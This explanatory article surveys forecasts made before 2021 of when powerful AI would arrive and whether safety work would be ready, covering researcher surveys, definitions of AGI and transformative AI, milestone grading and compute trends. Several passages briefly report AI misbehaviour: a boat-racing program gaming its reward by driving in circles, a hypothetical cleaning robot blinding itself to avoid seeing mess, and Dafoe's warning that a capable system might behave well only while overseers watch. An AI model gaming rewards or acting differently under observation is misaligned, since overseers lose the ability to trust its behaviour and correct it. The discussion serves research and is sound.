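# When powerful AI was expected to be deployed, and whether safety work would be ready: assessments made before 2021

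## What was being forecast, and what counted as being ready

Forecasts of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do most or all of the work that people do, or will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Between about 2014 and 2020, academics, research institutes, a charitable funder and the companies building AI made many such forecasts. Some of the same people also asked whether anyone would know by then how to make such machines safe. Their answers are hard to compare because one forecaster gave the year in which a laboratory could build a system, while another gave the year in which it would change ordinary life. "Safe" could also describe either a car that brakes in time or a superhuman machine that does what its makers intend.

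### The period and the people

The period opens with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could be very hard to control, so the means of control had to exist before the machine did. In January 2016 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, published its account of AlphaGo, the program that two months later beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Image recognition was also improving fast. On a standard test where people err about 5 percent of the time, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report. People making forecasts in 2016 knew of such advances but had not yet seen a program write a page of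 passable prose on request. The San Francisco laboratory OpenAI later produced two language models, which are programs trained to predict text. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages for fear of misuse. The much larger GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples.

Academic machine learning researchers appear here mostly as survey respondents, though a few, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, wrote about the risks. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied the long-run dangers. AI Impacts, a small research group, collected evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on the theory of controlling very advanced systems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding work on AI around 2015 and 2016.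 The laboratories, chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, built the systems and employed people to work on their safety.

These groups overlapped considerably. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the best-known survey of the period, had authors from the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and Yale, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Karnofsky, named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers who had most shaped his thinking on when such AI might come. All three were his friends, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. With colleagues, the same three also wrote the period's best-known list of practical safety problems. Agreement between two of these organisations is therefore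 weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Four dates and the lag between them

When a given AI system will arrive can have four answers. *Feasibility* is when a well-resourced laboratory could build the system, whether or not anyone wants it. *Release* is when a developer lets outsiders use it. *Mass deployment* is when a large share of people or firms use it. *Safety readiness* is when the methods, tests and institutions exist to deploy that particular system with acceptable risk. The first three have to come in that order, but safety readiness can come at any point in the sequence or not at all.

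The *safety lag* is the time between a system being deployable and safety readiness for it. If F is the year of feasibility and S the year of safety readiness, and if a laboratory could deploy the system as soon as it is feasible, then

L = S − F.

A positive lag means that the system came first. A negative one means that the safety work finished early.

Take an invented system that prescribes drugs without a doctor. Suppose it becomes feasible in 2030, its developer releases it in 2032, safety readiness comes in 2034 and most clinics use it by 2037. The lag is 2034 − 2030, or four years, and for two of those years the patients of the first clinics to buy it are at unacceptable risk. Now move a single date. If better testing methods bring safety readiness forward to 2028, the lag becomes −2, and no patient ever meets an unready system. Suppose instead that safety readiness stays at 2034 and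 the developer simply holds the product back until then. The lag is still four years, because the safety work is as late as before, but nobody outside the laboratory bears the consequences. And if clinics adopt the system so eagerly that mass deployment comes in 2033, the same four-year lag exposes most of the population. (For the machines that worried Bostrom, holding back the release would be less of a comfort, since something able to outwit its keepers is dangerous inside the laboratory too.)

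Nobody knew these years in advance, so a careful forecaster gave a *timeline*, meaning a probability for each possible date of arrival, and the lag was therefore uncertain too. It also mattered whether S depended on F. If safety research runs on its own schedule, each year of delay in building the system takes a year off the lag. But Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, described the possibility that the safety problem might be manageable given two years of work on the finished system, and nearly impossible without them. In that case S is F + 2, and a later arrival would not shorten the lag.

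### Feasibility, not adoption

Most of the published forecasts concern feasibility alone. In the 2016 survey, the researchers followed their definition of advanced AI with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay, respondents were to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. The researchers separately asked when machines *could be built* to do every occupation. The answers forecast what machines could do if employers chose to use them, although Grace and colleagues' phrase in their abstract, "automating all human jobs", is easy to misread as a forecast about employment.

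Anyone who wanted a date for mass deployment therefore had to take a forecast of feasibility and add a guess about the delay that would follow. History suggested a long delay. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), using a scheme from the scholar Robert Ayres, dates the wave of change that brought electric lighting, telephones and motors to about 1860–1900. Regulators can also lengthen the delay on purpose. American policy on self-driving cars in 2016, as the National Science and Technology Council described it, was to permit more uses as evidence of safe operation built up, so that mass deployment would wait for safety readiness.

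But software may spread faster than power stations. Dafoe pointed out that training an AI system may take far more computing power than running it, in which case the machines that trained the system could immediately run thousands of copies. In the 2016 survey, advanced AI had to do each task more cheaply than a human worker, which removes one of the usual reasons for slow adoption. The survey's narrow tasks carried no such condition, so a very expensive laboratory demonstration would have satisfied the wording. The wait between feasibility and mass use should therefore be longer for those tasks than for advanced AI, though law, liability and habit could delay either.

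### Three names for powerful AI

Forecasters also disagreed about what they were forecasting. Surveys asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents could ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had required only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical person. As Grace and colleagues noted, the looser definition should, other things equal, yield earlier dates, so a later forecast in 2016 need not mean that experts had grown more pessimistic about progress.

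Definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) emphasised breadth, but differed over how much breadth and what level of ability it required. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The National Science and Technology Council required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Dafoe required only the ability to reason broadly across domains, and accepted that an AGI might reason less well than an adult. A program with the common sense of a four-year-old could qualify, on the theory that it would quickly use a computer's memory and speed to become much more formidable.

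Karnofsky defined *transformative AI* by its effect on the world rather than its resemblance to people, as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed test that a system could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives the change. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human labour. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

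Readers kept taking Karnofsky's "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than he intended. To show the intended scale, his colleague Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019). The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or either world war did. Muehlhauser added that the full effects need not have been felt by the forecast date. So although the term was defined by AI's effects, forecasts usually gave the date when the system would be developed, and they too were in effect forecasts of feasibility. Other writers had meanwhile used "transformative" more loosely. Dafoe used it for "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", a deliberately intermediate standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four rival definitions and proposed "radically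 transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution and "transformative" for those comparable to electricity.

A hypothetical system shows how much the choice matters. It reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and directs robotic laboratories, and without human help it develops a source of energy so cheap that it transforms the world economy. But it has no general competence outside science, and cannot drive, nurse, teach children or run a shop.

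| Term and source | What a system has to do | The research system |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Fails |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Fails |
| AGI, OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Fails |
| AGI, National Science and Technology Council | Match a person across all cognitive tasks | Fails |
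| AGI, Dafoe | Reason broadly across domains | Fails |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | Cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Passes |

Two statements from 2016 that seem to conflict could both be right. In May, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. In October, the letter introducing the White House report said it was very unlikely that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence in the same span. If the research system were built in that time, it would bear out Karnofsky's concern without contradicting the White House. Many people would also call a one-in-ten chance "very unlikely".

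### Three meanings of safety

When safety work would be ready depends just as heavily on how safety is defined. For engineers and most government officials, AI safety meant the reliability of products that were on sale or soon would be. The National Science and Technology Council saw the main difficulty as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen, and looked to aircraft, bridges and power plants for lessons. Specialists in machines that act on the physical world already had such successes, including a formal proof of the American aircraft collision-avoidance system, but their methods often did not work for machine learning. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divided safety work into four parts. Verification means checking whether a system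 meets its specification, and validity is whether the specification was the right one. Security concerns tampering by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

At the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, safety mainly meant *alignment*, getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and the concern was with systems much stronger than any that existed. Dafoe wrote that existing systems had accidents because they were "too dumb", while more advanced ones might have them because they were "too clever" and found solutions nobody wanted. Small examples of the second kind already existed, such as a boat-racing program that earned its reward by driving in circles.

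In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to connect the engineers' concern with the philosophers'. They wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning, using the example of an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time or switch off its own vision so that it saw no mess. They thought discussing superintelligence often led to needless speculation, so they chose problems that researchers could study experimentally right away and that should matter more as systems grew stronger. Much of the laboratories' safety research was similar, so it is hard to classify as work on either present products or future machines.

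Safety could also mean rules and institutions. Dafoe called this work *governance* and distinguished it from safety, which he limited to the technical question of how to build AI. On its *About us* page, the Center for the Governance of AI describes its focus as the political challenges of transformative AI. The AI Now Institute in New York was also concerned with institutions, but it focused on the harm that existing systems were already doing.

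Many people sorted all these groups into a near-term and a long-term camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the split conflates four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. An algorithm already in use might entrench an injustice for generations, which would make it near-term by one measure and long-term by another. They classified AI Now as focused on present systems and immediate effects, the Center for the Governance of AI as focused on distant effects from AI at every level of capability, and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence as covering a wider range than either.

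The evidence that would show readiness also differs. A manufacturer can establish reliability largely by testing, if the tests resemble real conditions. Dafoe warned that tests may not be enough for strong systems, because a capable machine could model its overseers and behave well only while they watch. Institutions are ready when somebody has the power to inspect a system and stop its use, which no laboratory experiment can establish. In the 2016 survey's question on priorities, AI Impacts counted the interpretation of existing algorithms, formal verification, long-term existential risks and public policy all as "AI safety research", so a researcher who asked for more of it might have had any one of these in mind.

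## Dates from surveys of AI researchers

The best-known forecast of the period, from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. They asked respondents for probabilities rather than the year HLMI would arrive, then turned each person's answers into a curve and averaged the curves. Some of their choices, above all the wording of the questions, could move the date by decades.

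### From 352 replies to one date

In May and June 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 percent) replied. The team paid respondents, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to answer. They also looked up public information on 399 people who had not replied. The non-respondents had been in the field longer than the respondents (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations. But neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the difference probably had little effect on the forecast date. The check could not detect differences of opinion unrelated to this public information.

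Each person who received the HLMI question supplied three points on a timeline. Half saw a "fixed probabilities" version and gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half saw a "fixed years" version and gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The 40 should have been 50, but AI Impacts reports a typing error.)

To get from three points to a full timeline, the researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Such a curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100 percent, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and its scale in years. If a respondent attached probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ to the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the researchers chose the curve G that made this sum as small as possible:

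(p₁ − G(t₁))² + (p₂ − G(t₂))² + (p₃ − G(t₃))².

A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general match three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the method using data from a 2023 repeat of the survey. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98 percent. Such distortions had little effect on the group average, which hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

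The mean of all respondents' probabilities reached 10 percent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

A mean of this kind may not match anyone's opinion. For example, if one researcher in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine give it no chance by then, the mean is 10 percent. Something similar happened at the early end of the 2016 curve, where a minority with very short timelines brought the group's 10 percent date forward to 2025. According to AI Impacts, the median answer for the 10 percent date was 15 years, and the median chance of HLMI within ten years was only 1 percent.

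### One event, several dates

The two versions of the question produced inconsistent timelines. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50 percent likely gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years gave a median answer of 30 percent, when consistency required 50. The researchers had assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference.

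Answers to the two versions differed more for distant events. For truck driving, respondents to both versions gave a 50 percent chance within ten years. For the job of AI researcher, one half of the sample gave a 50 percent chance within 50 years, while the other half gave 10 percent. Grace and colleagues found that wording affected answers to all their prediction questions. Psychologists had documented the same effect elsewhere, but nobody had established which version gives better forecasts, so the team averaged the two conflicting sets of answers to get the year 2061.

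A second change of wording had a much larger effect. Some respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The averaged forecast gave this a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years.

These answers are incoherent when set beside the HLMI forecast. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so for any year t

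P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

Full automation must come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents dated it 77 years later. When the question fixed the number of years, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation. Respondents even expected machines to master every task before they could replace AI researchers. Different people answered the questions about HLMI and full automation, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have roughly agreed.

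One explanation is the order of the questions. Before the question on "full automation", respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that. Their median was 100 years for that occupation and 90 for full automation. They may have stayed close to the number they had just written down. Thinking about a very difficult job may instead have made them more realistic, in which case the later date is the better one, but the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

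*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), which reports on repeats of the survey, adds two other possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so anyone worried about a major war had a reason to give a later date for full automation. That difference seems too small to explain a 77-year gap. Respondents may also not connect tasks with occupations as tightly as the definitions do. To a machine learning researcher, a "task" can mean something with a dataset and a score, which is far easier than doing a whole job. The team concluded that they did not know what caused the gap.

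In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 magazine essay, Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled opinion and formed one on the spot. He compares them to the Americans in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". The 2016 answers partly support this. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, but 39 percent had thought about it a lot or a great deal. If Alexander is right, neither 2061 nor the date for full automation is what researchers "really" believed, and averaging the answers to differently worded questions does not uncover a true opinion.

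Most people who cite these surveys mention only one of the dates, so they have not had to face the problem. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 repeat, and seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski deals with the problem by pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight, which for 2023 gives a 50% chance by 2073.

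### Asia and North America

Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two largest national groups, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). A regression by Grace and colleagues that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the version of the question implies that a North American education was associated with a timeline nearly three times as long as an Asian education. Many of the Asian graduates worked outside Asia by then, so the gap did not simply reflect where respondents worked.

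The two groups agreed almost exactly on truck drivers, at a little over ten years, but differed by a factor of two on retail salespeople (10 years against 20) and by 64 years on full automation, so general optimism does not account for the gap. The paper does not explain the difference. The gap reappeared in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so it was not an accident of the 2016 sample, and the headline date therefore depends on where authors at two conferences had studied. *FAQ* (Grace 2025), a later defence of the surveys' methods, notes that in 2023 people educated in Asia were somewhat less likely than others to respond, so a perfectly representative sample would presumably have given a slightly earlier date.

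Respondents were largely unaware of how much they disagreed. More than half thought their own view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

### Other samples and other definitions

Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, thought an earlier, much-cited survey had asked the wrong people. For that survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people replied. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, on the looser "most professions" definition, was 2040. But 72 of the replies came from people at conferences devoted to building AGI, who might be expected to think it achievable soon. Only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and the median among those 29 was 2050.

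Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put the same question to 200 authors from general AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Their median answers were 2061, 2065 and 2039, respectively. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given dates closer to those of Walsh's lay readers than to those of his experts. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt to automation than the public feared.

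Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's definition, which was easier to meet than the one Grace and colleagues used. If the two groups of respondents thought alike, his date should have been clearly earlier than the comparable figure from Grace and colleagues' survey, which was 2057. It was not, so either his respondents were more sceptical or respondents do not pay much attention to definitions. Grace and colleagues described his question as almost identical to theirs and took his result as a sign that their own was sound.

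The survey of late 2019 points towards inattention. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the conferences used in 2016, and 296 gave usable forecasts. HLMI now meant that machines could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were averaged the same way. The date was no earlier, despite an easier definition and three more years of progress. The team also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey to forecast again using the old definition. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

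Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, had asked about a similar threshold a year earlier and obtained a much earlier date. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete replies. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that within 25 years, by about 2043, AI systems could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for at the level of a typical human. This date is earlier than 2060 partly because 45 of the replies came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees expected it sooner. The wording of the question probably also contributed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities version, while Zhang and colleagues averaged both versions and found that fixed probabilities made timelines 57 percent shorter.

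Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about 99 percent of tasks, and the median forecast doubled from 25 years to 50. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on whether a definition requires "almost all" tasks or "all" of them.

| Survey | Whom they asked | What machines must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups, 72 of them from AGI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
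| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| The same survey | A random subset | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI authors; 101 roboticists | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061; 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90 percent of paid tasks; 99 percent | 2043; 2068 |
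| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine learning authors | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |

These numbers barely reflect researchers who thought HLMI would never come. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" but left those answers out of their averages. About 4 percent of respondents gave that answer when asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and 17 percent did for a 90 percent chance. The 2016 method used gamma curves, which must eventually approach 100 percent, so it could not represent "never" either.

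Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought the alarm about superintelligence was misplaced, ran a survey in March 2016 that did record sceptical views. According to Walsh, 80 Fellows of the main American AI association said when they expected a machine much cleverer than the best human minds in practically every field. None said within ten years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said more than 25, and 25 percent said never. Hardly any of the Fellows, then, thought superintelligence was close. But "more than 25 years" covered every date after 2041, so someone who expected it in 2045 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2300. Most of the Fellows' answers were therefore consistent with Müller and Bostrom's median.

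### How the milestones turned out

Grace and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should be expected to forecast AI progress well, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They answered that progress in many technologies is fairly regular over the long run even when single breakthroughs are not, and that averaging many forecasts usually improves on a typical individual's. They also asked respondents about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Respondents gave at least even odds that 20 of them would be feasible within ten years, by the middle of 2026.

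Levermore (2023) graded the milestones after six and a half years, using a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, where an event that occurs counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 50 and 10 percent, and only the first occurs. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.09. If the third event had also occurred, its squared difference would have been 0.81 and the score 0.36. Lower scores are better, a perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance scores 0.25.

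Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the respondents had in effect predicted about 9. They scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if they had placed every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had placed every milestone closer by the same factor. This suggests that the respondents had the overall pace about right.

Respondents did less well at picking which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31 percent chance and also scored 0.21. Some of this is due to the grading method. Where respondents gave a milestone a 10 percent chance after five years and 50 percent after ten, Levermore counted the forecast as 10 percent. Six milestones graded this way came true, and they account for about 70 percent of the total penalty, so a finer method would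 probably have produced a somewhat better score. The score also depends on judgments about individual milestones. Levermore first arrived at 0.19, and reconsidering two milestones raised it to 0.21, according to Rethink Priorities, where the analysis originated.

Other graders disagreed about which milestones had been met. Zhang and colleagues treated the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met by DeepMind's Agent57 in March 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both marked it as unmet in 2023. Alexander counted the high-school essay as achieved in 2023, while Levermore, writing in March of that year, did not.

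Alexander was impressed all the same. By his count the respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome, for the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside the range they were 90 percent sure of. He singled out their 2023 date for the essay as "exactly right". But that date was the median from the fixed-probabilities version, and people who saw the fixed-years version gave the essay only a 25 percent chance by 2026. The averaged forecast, which reached even odds in 2026, was about three years late, which is still good for a task that no program could do in 2016.

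| Milestone | Even odds in 2016 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Met by 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met in 2023, by Alexander's grading |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Unmet in 2023 |
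| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | about 2060 | AI proving new theorems by the dozen in 2026 |

By 2023, Levermore had noticed that AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Laundry folding is the clearest case of excessive optimism. Respondents had thought it one of the easier tasks on the list, but when the question was asked again in 2022, the expected date had slipped to 2027.

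The largest error, by contrast, was a date that was too late, for mathematics. The respondents of 2016 had dated original mathematical research later than any of the other 31 milestones, and less than two years before HLMI. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster recalls predicting in January 2026 that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. With five months of the year left, and with AI proving dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous. Whether AI has met the 2016 milestone is also arguable, because the wording requires the machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose what to prove. But the ability to prove new theorems, which was the hard part, arrived more than thirty years before the date the survey gave.

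None of this is much evidence about whether the 2061 date is right. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, which is consistent with the 10 percent chance forecast for that year, and the even-odds date is still decades away. People who were right about poker and essays may not be right about HLMI. In their 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts for the milestones and their forecast for HLMI, so the long-range date does not seem to rest on the short-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts cannot have a track record on AGI, because there has never been one.

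### The later surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost the same questions, and 738 authors from the same two conferences responded (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). They gave even odds of HLMI by 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. Their date for full automation was later, moving from 2136 to 2164 (the 2016 figure varies by a couple of years with the rounding).

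OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When the researchers repeated the survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, the HLMI date had moved earlier, to 2047, and the full-automation date to 2116. Respondents from the four new venues gave answers similar to those from the original two, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

| Survey year | HLMI, even odds | Full automation, even odds | Gap |
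|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The old inconsistencies persisted in 2023, when the fixed-probabilities version of the question put HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the previous year's combined forecast of 37, which suggests that opinion had really changed. But the 17-year gap between the two versions was still larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date. Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking people how long they had worked in their own area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. If a field had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, for example, it would need another forty at the same rate. The median of these projections was 19 years, close to the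 direct HLMI forecast of 24 and far below the 93 years for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier date, though reaching human level in one area of research is a much smaller achievement than mastering every task.

Alexander used the 2022 answers to cast doubt on the successes of the 2016 survey. Nine milestones had been reached by the time he wrote, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected, and eight of them before the date by which respondents gave even a 10 percent chance. Some had been reached before the questionnaire went out. For example, the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. According to Alexander, ChatGPT then met five more within months, though respondents had put them four to ten years away.

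He suggests that people answer such questions with a number of years that feels right for something hard but not impossible, whatever the current year. If they always said "six years", their dates would slip by six years between 2016 and 2022. If they had a real date in mind and learned nothing new, their dates would not slip. The median slip was three years. On this view, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because AI happened to advance at about the pace their habits implied, and the same habits led to worse forecasts in 2022. The HLMI forecast fits his account less well, since it stayed at almost the same calendar year.

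A fourth survey took place in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were coming soon. Other groups have kept finding that forecasters are too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute polls domain experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models. The institute's newer poll, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), opened on 20 April 2026. One question was how long a software task, measured by the time a person would need, an AI system could complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The record was an hour and a half, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the poll still open, the testing group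 METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

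## Dates from computing trends and from inside the laboratories

Surveys ask researchers for a date and let them choose how to arrive at it. A few forecasters instead used trends in *compute*, the number of calculations that computers perform while training an AI system. They calculated a date by estimating how much compute transformative AI would need and how fast the affordable amount would grow. Other forecasts came from people who worked in the laboratories or advised their funders, and these people mostly expected powerful AI sooner than the survey respondents did.

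### A trend that could not last

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used to train about 15 well-known AI systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. It used 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations) by direct counting and 0.0058 by the rougher method. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 300,000 times as much.

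The largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year. Had they doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, they would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period. Better chips explained a small part of the difference. Most of it came from laboratories using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would soon stop, and gave the chance of rapid progress as a reason to start work on safety and misuse immediately.

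*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long spending on the largest AI experiments could keep growing. The price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's formula slightly overstates these intervals, which should be about 1.05 and 1.3 years.) AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research in a year. The American government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1 percent of national income, the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. If costs kept rising at that rate, companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Much cheaper chips might add three or four years. Greg Brockman of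 OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

As *On AI and Compute* recounts, such fast growth in computing looked at first like evidence that powerful AI was close, but some readers came to think it suggested that powerful AI was further away. They reasoned that if progress since 2012 had depended on spending that could not keep growing, progress would slow when growth in spending did.

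Growth slowed sooner than Carey's limits required. GPT-3, in 2020, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, when the trend implied several hundred times as much. Since 2010 the compute behind notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Its highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 6,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total. Tenfold growth every year would have made it nearly a billion times. Epoch has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, so the true maximum may be higher, but not by enough to match the old trend. Growth was still fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion, the same sum Carey thought a government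 might just afford.

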